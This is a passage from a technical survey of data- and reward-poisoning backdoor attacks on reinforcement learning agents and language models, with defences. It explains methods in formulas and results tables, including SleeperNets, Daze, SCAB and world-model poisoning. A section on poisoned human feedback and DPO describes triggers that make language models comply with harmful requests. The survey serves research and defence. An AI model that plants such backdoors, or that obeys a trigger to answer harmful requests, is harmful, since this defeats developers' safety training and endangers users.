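An agent that starts elsewhere or has another goal may never reach the chosen state. Foley and colleagues also tried a trigger that can appear in any state, a faint pattern of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen. In Breakout, agents with this backdoor took the intended action with an average probability of at least 97% across 1,024 different screens.

Foley and colleagues' attack did not transfer to another agent, even in the same game. When they computed the image changes from one Breakout agent and used them to poison all of another agent's training data, the second agent never took the intended action. The attacker needs the victim's current parameters to calculate the gradients, and has to produce new poisoned images as those parameters change.

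### Why fixed rewards fail in some environments

SleeperNets starts from a proof that no fixed reward change works in every environment. Suppose the attacker gives a reward of $c$ for the target action in a poisoned state and $-c$ for any other action, as TrojDRL does with $c=1$. For any $c$, Rathbun and colleagues construct one environment where the trigger doesn't change the victim's behaviour and another where the attack damages normal behaviour.

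In the first environment, a non-target action, unlike the target action, leads to a state where the agent collects a reward of $c$ at every step from then on. At $\gamma=0.9$, those future rewards have a discounted value of $9c$ when the agent chooses its action. The attacker's rewards favor the target action by only $2c$, so the victim gives up the attacker's bonus and takes the non-target action.

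The second environment has a fast and a slow route to a finish that pays $c$. The slow route passes through one more state. The trigger appears in each state along the way with probability $\beta$, and an agent that obeys it earns $c$ each time. The slow route therefore offers more chances of a bonus, and it becomes the better choice if

$$\gamma+\beta>1.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a poisoning rate just above 1% is enough to make the agent dawdle even without the trigger. The bonus for entering cell 5 caused the same problem by making the agent circle instead of finishing its task.

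Both environments depend on $c$, so an attacker who knows the environment might still find a fixed reward that works there.

### A reward that depends on the state's value

SleeperNets removes both problems by cancelling the future. If the victim takes action $a$ in a poisoned state and arrives in $s'$, the attacker sets the reward to

$$\mathbb 1[a=a^+]-\gamma V(s'),$$

where the first term is 1 for the target action and 0 otherwise. The victim adds the value of what comes next, $\gamma V(s')$, and the two terms cancel. The target action is then worth exactly 1 and every other action exactly 0, whatever happens afterwards.

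The attacker also corrects the reward for the previous step, so that arriving in a poisoned state is worth the same as arriving in the ordinary one. In the grid, a lit cell is worth 1 to an obedient agent, while an unlit cell 1 is worth 0.8 to an agent heading for cell 3. The attacker therefore subtracts $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ from the reward for moving into a lit cell 1. With this correction, ordinary states keep their original values, and the agent has no reason to seek or avoid the trigger.

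Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal under these rewards exactly when it always takes the target action in poisoned states and is optimal for the original task in all others. The proof assumes that the victim converges to an optimal policy, that the attacker knows the values exactly and that the trigger never occurs naturally. The last assumption rules out triggers like the one in LavaWorld. In practice, the attacker estimates the values from the rewards in each completed episode, which requires control of the victim's training process.

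The same formula gives different rewards for different goals. Suppose the attacker wants agents to move left whenever the light is on, and the light is rare enough that the next cell is unlit. If an agent heading for cell 3 is in a lit cell 2, moving left leads to a cell worth 0.8, so the attacker sets the reward to $1-0.72=0.28$. Moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0, so the agent moves left.

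If an agent heading for cell 1 receives the same rewards, moving left earns a reward of 0.28 and ends its episode. Moving right earns 0 and leads to cell 3, which has a value of 0.8 for this agent, for a total of 0.72. The agent moves right, although it would have moved left without any attack. An attacker with several victims would have to calculate new rewards for each goal.

If a single agent trains for many goals and its observation includes the current goal, the agent faces one larger MDP, so the theorem still applies. In the limit, one backdoor would then work for every goal the agent has trained on.

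### Results in six environments

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on two Atari games, a racing game, a highway merging task, a simulated robot car and a Bitcoin trading task. All the victim agents learned with PPO. The comparison is with the weaker version of TrojDRL. Task performance is the poisoned agent's return without the trigger, as a percentage of a clean agent's return, capped at 100%.

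| Environment | SleeperNets: success | TrojDRL: success | SleeperNets: task performance | TrojDRL: task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 96.5% | 81.3% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 97.0% | 26.6% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |

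TrojDRL's fixed rewards worked nearly as well as SleeperNets in the Atari games, where Kiourti and colleagues had tested them, but much worse in the driving tasks. The effect of the value term is clearest in Car Racing, where SleeperNets succeeded about 22% of the time with the term switched off and 97% to 100% of the time with it fully on.

These are the best results from several settings, averaged over three random seeds. On Highway Merge, with the value term fully on, success was 33.5% with a reward constant of 5 and 99.3% with a constant of 10. The trigger was a checkerboard for image-based agents, an extra bit of data for the trading agent, and, for the robot car, sensor readings of four vases around it in a world that contains only one.

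"Universal" therefore describes a method that an attacker can rerun and retune in each environment. Rathbun and colleagues measured success by adding the trigger to every observation in a normal episode, which tested each backdoor in many states but not across several tasks. Safety Car comes closest to a test across tasks, because its agent senses where its goal is, but the results are averaged over all goal positions.

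### Keeping rewards within their natural range

SleeperNets can push rewards far outside their natural range. In Q*bert, where natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, the poisoned rewards ranged from about −5 to +6. Many standard implementations clip rewards, which would remove most of the attack. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who must keep rewards within the natural range.

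They first show that changing rewards alone is then not enough. Suppose the target action ends the episode with no reward, while another action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. The attacker can give the target action a reward of at most 1, but the alternative has a discounted return of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least 1 for any $\gamma\ge0.5$. Forcing the victim to take the target action during training doesn't help, because the victim then experiences how bad that action is.

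The inception attack changes the record of what the victim did. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps where the victim chose a good action, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. In the grid, for example, an agent in cell 2 moves right and reaches its goal. The altered record shows the light on and the agent moving down to reach the same goal. The victim learns that moving down from cell 2 when the light is on ends the episode with a reward of 1, without ever having experienced the real result of that move.

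In the example with the endless rewards, the target action now appears to be worth $1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, one more than the alternative. Rathbun and colleagues prove that in any MDP the target action becomes at least as good as every other action in poisoned states, while the best policy for the ordinary task stays the same. The proof assumes that the attacker always knows the best action. The practical version, Q-Incept, estimates the best action by training its own value network on the victim's experience.

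The experiments compared three attacks on PPO agents, all restricted to rewards within the range seen so far. CAGE-2 is a task in which the agent defends a computer network.

| Environment | Share of steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
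| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

SleeperNets' success rate on Highway Merge fell from 100% to 1.5% when its rewards had to stay in range, even with 20 times as many poisoned steps. All three attacks succeeded easily on Breakout, probably because a player can often stand still for several steps without harm. Q-Incept's success rate on CAGE-2 stayed below 5% without the altered actions.

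Highway Merge was the hardest environment for Q-Incept. All its rewards are positive, so the attacker cannot impose a real penalty, and agents learn the task so quickly that the attacker's value network has little time to become accurate. Training that network in advance raised the attack's success rate to 93%, but this would require the attacker to already have access to the environment.

The agents generally did as well at their own tasks under Q-Incept as under the other two attacks. The clearest exception was Pacman, where agents with 0.1% of steps poisoned scored an average of 457 under Q-Incept and 585 under SleeperNets, though Q-Incept had a higher success rate, 60% compared with 43%.

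The main experiments cover one algorithm. In a preliminary test on Q*bert, Rathbun and colleagues also attacked DQN agents. The attack had a success rate of 92.6%, and the attacked agents' return was 14,092, slightly above the 13,724 of clean agents. The researchers had to adapt the method because DQN reuses old experience for a long time, and records poisoned early in training may become less effective as the agent's policy changes. The attacker therefore altered the data each time the agent drew on it.

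As with SleeperNets, the attacker started from scratch for every victim. The altered records also depend on the task, because an action that is good for one goal may be bad for another. For example, an agent heading for cell 1 would learn nothing useful to the attacker from a record in which moving right from cell 2 was a success.

### Penalties that need no trigger

Other attacks assume even less about the victim but do not use a trigger. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present an attack on any efficient learner, meaning one that mostly takes optimal or nearly optimal actions during training. The attacker knows neither the learner's algorithm nor the environment's dynamics and rewards.

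Their 2023 paper sets out the method, the adaptive target attack. At every step, the attacker subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\widehat R(s,a)=R(s,a)-\Delta\cdot d\big(a,\pi^\dagger(s)\big).$$

The distance $d$ lies between 0 and 1. If the actions are discrete, $d$ is 0 for the target action and 1 for every other action. If they are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, $d$ grows with the gap between the victim's action and the target. The attacker only has to store the target policy and compare its actions with the victim's.

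The victim now trains in a fixed environment with false rewards, as in the reward attacks of Rakhsha and colleagues on small environments. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) used the same approach to make agents with neural networks perform badly. An efficient learner should learn this environment as well as any other. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-p$, the average distance between its actions and the optimal ones over $T$ steps is at most $\delta$. Xu and Singh prove that if the target policy is optimal under the false rewards, the average distance from the target is at most $\delta+p$ and the total change to the rewards is at most $(\delta+p)\,T\,\Delta$. With $\delta=0.04$, $p=0.01$ and $\Delta=2$, the victim of a million-step attack would be off target by at most 0.05 on average, and the attacker would change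 the rewards by at most 100,000 in total.

Much depends on the target policy being optimal under the false rewards. This holds only if $\Delta$ is large enough, which an attacker who doesn't know the environment cannot check. With continuous actions, a small departure from the target reduces the victim's reward very little, so the best policy under the false rewards may still differ slightly from the target.

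Xu and Singh report success with several target policies, environments and learners, including DQN variants and TD3, an algorithm for continuous control. This is evidence that the method works on different learners without the attacker knowing their algorithms.

The penalty could also work across goals, since its formula doesn't depend on the victim's own rewards. When agents choose from a finite list of actions, it is the uniform penalty described earlier, so a large enough $\Delta$ would force the same target policy on every agent in a family, unless the rewards are clipped. However, Xu and Singh's theory covers only one reward function at a time.

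## Poisoned simulators, world models and reward data shared by many tasks

An attacker using Xu and Singh's penalty has to add it to each victim's reward signal, so attacking ten tasks requires access to ten training runs. But developers often build many agents on one component that somebody else supplied, such as a simulator, a practice opponent, a dynamics model or a set of human judgements. An attacker who corrupts that component once can influence every training run that uses it.

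An attacker with access to a task may still be unable to control it, as with the wall in the six-cell grid. In 2026, researchers published attacks on simulators, world models and reward data, but few of their experiments use the same corrupted component for more than one task.

### Simulators without access to rewards

Widely used robot simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, while the victim's own code computes the reward. A malicious simulator developer therefore can't read or change the rewards, so can't use backdoor attacks like TrojDRL and SleeperNets, which depend on that access. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Daze, a backdoor attack that needs no access to the rewards.

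Daze works because acting at random is worse than acting sensibly in almost any task. Occasionally, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator does not carry it out but returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent continues as normal. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps.

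The agent therefore loses little or no reward by taking the target action when the trigger appears, but if it takes another action, it loses as much as it would by acting at random. It also never sees the real result of the target action in these states, however dangerous that action may be after deployment.

For any policy $\pi$ and state $s$, some action $a$ satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s,a)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{a'\sim\mathcal U(A)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a')\big],$$

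where $\mathcal U(A)$ picks an action uniformly at random, because the best of several values is never below their average. Rathbun and colleagues assume in addition that choosing at random is never part of an optimal policy. They then prove that any policy that is optimal in the poisoned simulator always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and is also optimal for the victim's original task. The attack does not depend on the reward function, so the theorem covers every goal for which the assumption holds. In theory, one poisoned simulator therefore works for all these goals and from all start states.

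In the practical version, an agent that obeys the trigger uses up a step and ends in the same state. Suppose the trigger in the six-cell grid is a light that rarely comes on, and an agent heading for cell 3 sees it in cell 4. With the usual penalty of 0.1 for the lost step, obeying is worth $-0.1+0.9\times0.62=0.458$. If ignoring the light leads to one random move followed by normal play, ignoring it is worth 0.539, so the agent does better to ignore it. With two random moves, ignoring it is worth only 0.434, so the agent obeys. Obeying is then the better choice for every goal cell and every starting cell in this grid.

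The main experiments used PPO agents. In three MuJoCo tasks, the trigger appeared in 1% of steps and the target action set every motor command to −1, making the simulated robots fall over or stop. Two other tasks used camera images. In Intersection, a wheeled robot must cross a junction without hitting another vehicle, and in Waiter, a robot carries a ball to a table. An attack counted as successful if every part of the agent's action was within 0.2 of the target.

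| Task | Daze: success | TrojDRL: success | SleeperNets: success | Return with Daze | Return of a clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

TrojDRL and SleeperNets had full access to the rewards, but they were designed for short lists of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous actions. That adaptation may explain the two attacks' poor results. In four Atari games, where no adaptation was necessary, Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time and SleeperNets 100%.

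Rathbun and colleagues then ran the Intersection and Waiter agents on physical robots. With the trigger in view, the wheeled robot accelerated, barely turning, and crashed, while the robot carrying the ball turned sharply and dropped it. The researchers believe this is the first reinforcement learning backdoor to cause harmful behaviour in real robots. They report videos and speed measurements from two runs but no success rate, which shows that the backdoor can work on physical robots but not how reliably.

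Each agent in these experiments trained on its own task. The same rule with the same settings worked for all three MuJoCo robots, which shows that the attack can work across environments. This is stronger evidence than the SleeperNets results, where the attacker had to calculate new rewards for every victim. Additional tests cover agents that use other learning algorithms, TD3 and DQN. Only the theorem supports the claim that Daze works across goals. Training the wheeled robot for several destinations in one poisoned simulator would test that claim.

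### Agents supplied as training opponents

Developers of game-playing agents can train them against an agent downloaded from someone else. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an opponent can plant a backdoor in the developer's agent by making only legal moves. The supply-chain backdoor attack, SCAB, works without access to the victim's observations, rewards or policy.

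The malicious opponent contains two policies. One plays to win. The other, $\pi_{\text{rwd}}$, loses as quickly as possible, and the attacker trains it to solve

$$\pi_{\text{rwd}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi^{\text{opp}}}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_k\gamma^k R^{\text{opp}}_k\Big],$$

where $\pi^{\text{opp}}$ is the policy of whoever plays against it and $R^{\text{opp}}_k$ is that player's reward after $k$ steps. The minimum prepares the policy for the player who is worst at taking advantage of its mistakes, so the attacker does not need to know how well the victim plays.

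In training, the opponent normally plays to win. Occasionally it performs the trigger, which in the main experiments is doing nothing for four steps in a row. A separate network infers from the opponent's observations what the victim did next. If the victim responded with the actions the attacker wants, the opponent switches to the losing policy until it has given up a set amount of reward. The victim's learning algorithm credits the resulting reward to the response. After training, any opponent that knows the trigger can use it.

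Liu and colleagues tested SCAB in three Atari games with a trigger probability of 3%. The victims used PPO or DQN with either a convolutional network (CNN), which took the last ten frames as input, or a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which could also retain information from earlier frames.

| Game | Network | Trigger success, PPO | Trigger success, DQN | PPO victim's return without triggers | PPO victim's return with triggers in 30% of steps |
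|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | CNN | 34.4% | 31.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 39.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | CNN | 35.0% | 33.8% | 87.6 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 86.5% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Surround | CNN | 67.3% | 53.4% | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 84.4% | 9.0 | 0.7 |

The abstract of *Fox in the Henhouse* reports a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% loss of return. Only the Boxing victim trained using PPO with an LSTM reached both figures, and its return fell that far only with triggers in 30% of steps. With triggers in 5% of steps, its return fell only from 82.6 to 75.1. In Pong, triggers failed more than half the time. Victims with an LSTM were easier to attack, probably because the easy points come some time after the action that earned them.

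The 3% is the probability of starting a trigger, though the paper also describes it as the share of corrupted data. Each trigger is followed by a period of deliberate losing, so the attack may affect more than 3% of the victim's experience.

The attack is also not always hard to notice. In Pong, a PPO victim with a CNN averaged 18.9 without triggers after training against a clean opponent. Its score fell to 15.3 at a trigger probability of 3% and to 12.2 at 5%.

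The attacker fully trains the opponent before it faces the victim, so the same opponent can be used to attack any learner in the same game. The results for two algorithms and two kinds of network are evidence that the attack works on different learners. Liu and colleagues started triggers at random moments over 1,000 episodes, so the success rates cover many situations within each game.

Liu and colleagues did not vary the victim's goal, which the attack depends on. In these games the victim gains when its opponent loses. A victim rewarded in Pong for keeping the ball in play would gain nothing from an opponent that misses on purpose. They also adapted SCAB to cooperative games, but a developer who reuses the same opponent for a different objective may not spread the backdoor.

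### World models that serve several goals

Some agents learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state after each action. A planner uses the model to simulate many action sequences, scores the predicted outcomes, takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Developers can reuse the model for a new goal by changing how the planner scores outcomes. An error in the model can therefore affect planning for many goals, much as a change to the real dynamics would.

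Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, present what they believe is the first poisoning attack on the dynamics of world models. The developer trains a world model on a million clean transitions, then fine-tunes it on 5,000 transitions collected locally, for example by a deployed robot. The attacker can change the recorded next state in up to 10% of these transitions, but not the current states, actions or rewards. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and training method.

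This is a destructive attack, intended only to lower the agent's return. The attacker begins by finding a harmful model $P_\psi$ that remains close to the true dynamics $P$:

$$\min_\psi\ J(P,\theta^*(\psi))+\lambda L(P_\psi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\psi)\in\arg\max_\theta J(P_\psi,\theta).$$

Here $\theta^*(\psi)$ is the behaviour that performs best in the false model, $J(P,\theta^*(\psi))$ is the return it earns in the real environment, and $L$ measures the model's prediction error. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the false model closer to the real environment.

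The attacker cannot install this model directly, so it looks for poisoned data that will lead the victim's training towards it. It selects the transitions that disagree most with the harmful model and adjusts their next states to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\big(1-\cos(G_{\text{real}},G_{\text{target}})\big)+\alpha\sum_i\Big(\|\tilde s'_i-s'_i\|-\|P_{\psi_0}(s_i,a_i)-s'_i\|\Big)^2.$$

$G_{\text{real}}$ is the gradient from training on the poisoned data, and $G_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient that would move the clean model towards the harmful one. The first term aligns the two gradients, as Foley and colleagues did with images. The second term makes the change from the true next state $s'_i$ to the false one $\tilde s'_i$ about as large as the clean model's prediction error, so that the altered records look ordinary.

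The attack mainly targeted TD-MPC2, an agent that plans three steps ahead. Across 12 simulated control tasks, it reduced the average return by 4% to 25%. In a task where a dog has to run, the return fell from 637 to 478. A version of the attack that made random changes did less damage in ten tasks but more in the other two, pushing an object and stacking cubes.

For these tests, Hu and colleagues chose settings that made the poisoned data hard to detect. In the simulated humanoid walking task, the return fell from 868 to 775 with $\alpha=0.99$. In separate tests with $\alpha=0.9$, it fell from 866 to 521, but varied widely between episodes. When the attacker could alter 30% of the records, the return fell to 242. Adding clean data reduced the damage, and the return was 679 with 500 poisoned transitions among 25,000 instead of 5,000.

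The damage also depended on how far ahead the agent planned. With 512 candidate sequences, the attack reduced the humanoid's return from 855 to 594 when the agent planned three steps ahead, and from 687 to 49 when it planned six steps ahead. This is probably because small errors add up over a longer imagined sequence. However, each figure comes from only ten episodes.

Two smaller experiments used one poisoned model for more than one goal or task. In one, a planner used the visual world model DINO-WM in the Push-T task to find actions whose predicted result was close to a given goal. Poisoning 15% of the fine-tuning data lowered the success rate from 92% to 77%. Hu and colleagues report only this overall rate, so it is unclear whether the losses were spread evenly across goals.

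Hu and colleagues ran the closest test of the idea that one manipulation can spread through a shared component. They designed poisoned data using a world model trained only on a simulated soccer task, then used the data to fine-tune a different model that served several tasks. The attacker didn't know the second model's weights or which tasks it would serve. The average return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 in the soccer task and from 1,290 to 1,064 in a pushing task that the attacker had not used.

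The returns in this experiment varied widely, with standard deviations between 382 and 692, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The tasks also involve different objects, so they are not a task family in the strict sense. Still, the experiment measured the effect of one poisoned dataset on two tasks, though it shows only that the attack can do damage in both. Hu and colleagues did not try to make the agent adopt a chosen behaviour, which would be harder to achieve for several goals at once.

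### Human feedback shared by many prompts

A language model's training can also be viewed as a family of tasks. The state is the text so far, an action is a choice of the next word or part of a word, and the dynamics append it to the text. Each prompt is a different start state.

Developers do not write a separate reward function for each prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model $r$ learns to score the answers they prefer more highly. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, its training maximises

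$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. One reward model serves every prompt, so this is a case where altering the reward can affect the whole family at once.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that an attacker could poison human preference comparisons to create a single trigger that made a language model comply with harmful requests across many prompts.

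The theory in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* helps to explain how altered comparisons can affect other prompts. It concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy has the form $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\propto\exp(\psi(s,a)^\top\theta)$, where $\psi(s,a)$ is a list of features of prompt $s$ and answer $a$, and the same parameters $\theta$ apply to every prompt. If an attacker reverses one comparison between answers $a_i$ and $a'_i$, the gradient of the training loss changes by

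$$o_i\,\beta\,\big(\psi(s_i,a_i)-\psi(s_i,a'_i)\big),$$

where $o_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on which answer people preferred, and $\beta$ is a constant in the training method. This change is the same whatever the current value of $\theta$. The attacker therefore has to find a set of reversals whose fixed contributions add up to the change that makes the target policy optimal.

If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy, the attack needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|_2/(2\beta)$ reversals. With $\beta=0.1$ and a gradient of length 10, that is at least 50. The attacker can only reverse comparisons that already exist, so a suitable set of reversals may not exist. Deciding whether one does is NP-hard in general.

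Because all prompts share $\theta$, reversing a comparison for one prompt can change the answers to others with similar features. If two groups of prompts shared no features, reversals in one would not affect the other. A trigger phrase gives the attacker a feature that can be added to any prompt. The theory concerns a full target policy without a trigger, and it is exact only for this simple kind of policy.

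Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, measured how well a trigger survives successive stages of training in four language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained on human preferences with DPO or PPO. The attacker could poison the example answers, the preferences or both, always with the same trigger phrase.

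Poisoning about 90 examples, 2% of those in which the model should refuse a request, made the fine-tuned models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Training on clean preferences then reduced this compliance rate to almost zero. However, the backdoor remained in a weakened form, and training on poisoned preferences could restore it.

For the smallest model, trained with DPO, the results were as follows.

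| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Harmful requests with the trigger that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget does better by splitting it between the stages. But they calculate the budget by adding percentages from two datasets of different sizes, so equal budgets can mean different numbers of altered records. The last row still shows that about 22 poisoned refusal examples, together with 1% of the preferences, were enough for the trigger to work every time.

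With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preferences had almost no effect on its own. Adding 2% poisoned refusal examples produced a strong backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. In a pipeline of fine-tuning, DPO and PPO, a clean round of DPO largely removed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, and poisoning the reward model afterwards could not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO was more likely to survive PPO.

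Sanderson and colleagues tested the triggers on harmful requests that the models had not seen in training. This is direct evidence that the poisoning works across start states, and it is stronger than the evidence for simulators or supplied opponents because one trained model faced many different prompts. However, every prompt asked for something the model should refuse. No one has tested whether the same poisoning would change the model's behaviour on a programming task or a request for medical advice.

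The attack also depends on how developers calculate rewards. In an appendix, Sanderson and colleagues discuss group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. They argue that GRPO is essentially robust to preference poisoning when a fixed rule checks the answers, for example by testing whether a mathematical result is correct, because training then uses no human preference labels that an attacker could alter.

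That argument covers only preference data. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an attack on training with automatically checked rewards. The attack plants a backdoor by poisoning only the prompts, and it has almost no effect on the model's ordinary training performance. The training data can therefore be unsafe even when the checker is trustworthy.

An attacker could also act before either kind of reward is used. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows poisoned pretraining data through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on 200 computer-terminal tasks with automatically checked rewards. The study keeps another 100 tasks for evaluation, which could show whether a backdoor planted in pretraining also works on tasks the agent never trained on.

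## Defences that draw on many tasks or environments

Agents that train in similar environments can share what they learn. Some defences use this shared knowledge to repair a poisoned agent, and others train one agent on many tasks so that it copes better with corrupted feedback.

### Repairing a policy with knowledge from other agents

An attacker who changes the heights in a terrain leaves the rest of the environment as it was. An agent that already knows how height affects movement only has to learn the real heights. *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023) presents a defence against TEPA and DBB-EPA based on this idea.

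During training, several separate agents, the clients, help a central server learn a model of the dynamics without sending it their raw experience. In each round, a client copies the server's parameters $\theta$, adjusts them with a gradient step on one part of its data and measures the prediction error on another part. The server then minimises the average error after adjustment,

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{fit}}(\theta)\big),$$

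where $K$ is the number of clients and $\alpha$ the step size. This is a form of meta-learning. The resulting parameters may not describe any one environment well, but they adapt quickly to each of them.

Before deployment, an agent with a poisoned policy copies the server's model, plays a few episodes in the real environment and adjusts the model to fit. It then improves its policy using experience simulated by the model.

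Xu and colleagues first tested this with ten clients on a 5 × 5 version of TEPA's terrain. They compared it with an agent that built its model alone, and with federated averaging, in which the server averages the clients' updates.

| Clients poisoned | Meta-learning | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Policy recovers | Policy recovers |
| 5 of 10 | Policy recovers | Recovery somewhat worse |
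| 10 of 10 | Recovery slightly slower and worse | No recovery |

With one poisoned client, two episodes in the real environment were enough for either shared model, while the agent working alone failed.

In a second test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The attacker tampered with all ten clients' environments. The agent trained with a pole of length 0.5 but then had to balance poles of length 0.1 to 0.9. With the shared model, an agent that learned action values reached nearly the maximum score of 500 within ten episodes. When it used a model it had built itself to repair the poisoned policy, it performed worse than with no repair. An agent that planned with its model benefited from building its own, but less than from using the shared one.

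The clients never had different goals, although in principle they could, because the server's model contains no rewards and each agent uses its own reward function during the repair. It is less clear what happens when the attacker makes the same change for every client, as in the collective attack of Bector and colleagues. The environments would then differ less from one another, and meta-learning needs that variation. Xu and colleagues do not compare identical changes with different ones.

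They also assume that the server and the clients' reports to it are secure. If they were not, the server's model would be another shared component that an attacker could corrupt.

### Training against corrupted rewards

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* is about agents that learn a new task without changing their parameters. Each agent is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and chooses its next action from a record of its recent actions and rewards. The attacks are destructive and happen at test time, after training is over, when an attacker can mislead the agent by corrupting the rewards in that record.

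AT-DPT starts from a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which has learned from many tasks to predict the best action from a record of past interactions. The transformer is then trained further against 200 attackers, one for each of 200 tasks. In every round, it acts in all the tasks while the attackers corrupt some of the rewards. Each attacker learns which changes reduce the true return most and is penalised if they exceed a budget. An outside source supplies the best actions, and the transformer learns to predict them from the corrupted records.

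The simplest tests used bandits with five actions. Each action's average reward was between 0 and 1, and individual rewards varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. In 40% of the steps, the attacker added a fixed amount to the reward, with a separate amount for each action. The $\ell_2$ norm of the five amounts could be at most 3. An attacker who changed only the best action's reward could lower its observed average by 1.2, enough to make it look like the worst action.

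But corruption of that size is also easy to detect with prior knowledge of normal rewards. If the best action has an average reward of 0.9, the corrupted rewards lie around −2.1, seven standard deviations below the lowest average any action can have. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* suggests that such prior knowledge is one reason for the method's success.

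The table gives the regret over 500 steps. Thompson sampling and UCB are standard bandit algorithms that learn each task from scratch. Their robust versions are designed to handle corrupted rewards, and the researchers tuned them for this test.

| Method | Attacker trained against that method | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
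| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT did far better than the other methods against trained attackers, even though its test attacker came from a separate training run, but it did no better than them under random attacks. A random attack also harmed its performance more than the attacker trained to target it, so its result of 24.2 against the trained attacker is not its worst case.

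Adaptive attackers, which are transformers that read the episode's history before choosing each false reward, raised AT-DPT's regret from 22.8 to 88.1, about the same as robust UCB's 85.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced AT-DPT's regret against them to 37.1, but raised it to 38.0 against the simpler attackers and from 13.8 to 21.3 with no attack. AT-DPT coped better with a bigger attack budget than with a new kind of attacker. After training with a budget of 1, it had a regret of 28.5 against a budget of 3.

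In a 5 × 5 grid with two hidden goals, one worth 1 per step and the other 2, AT-DPT's advantage was smaller. Each method again faced attackers trained against it. AT-DPT earned 242 per episode, DPT 144 and natural policy gradient, a conventional algorithm, 229. With no attack, AT-DPT earned 267 and DPT 307, so the protection reduced the return by about 13%. Natural policy gradient needed 100 episodes of practice on each task, whereas AT-DPT started each task with no data from it. In a 3D environment with camera images, AT-DPT earned 105 under attack, compared with 84 for PPO, but did slightly worse than PPO without an attack.

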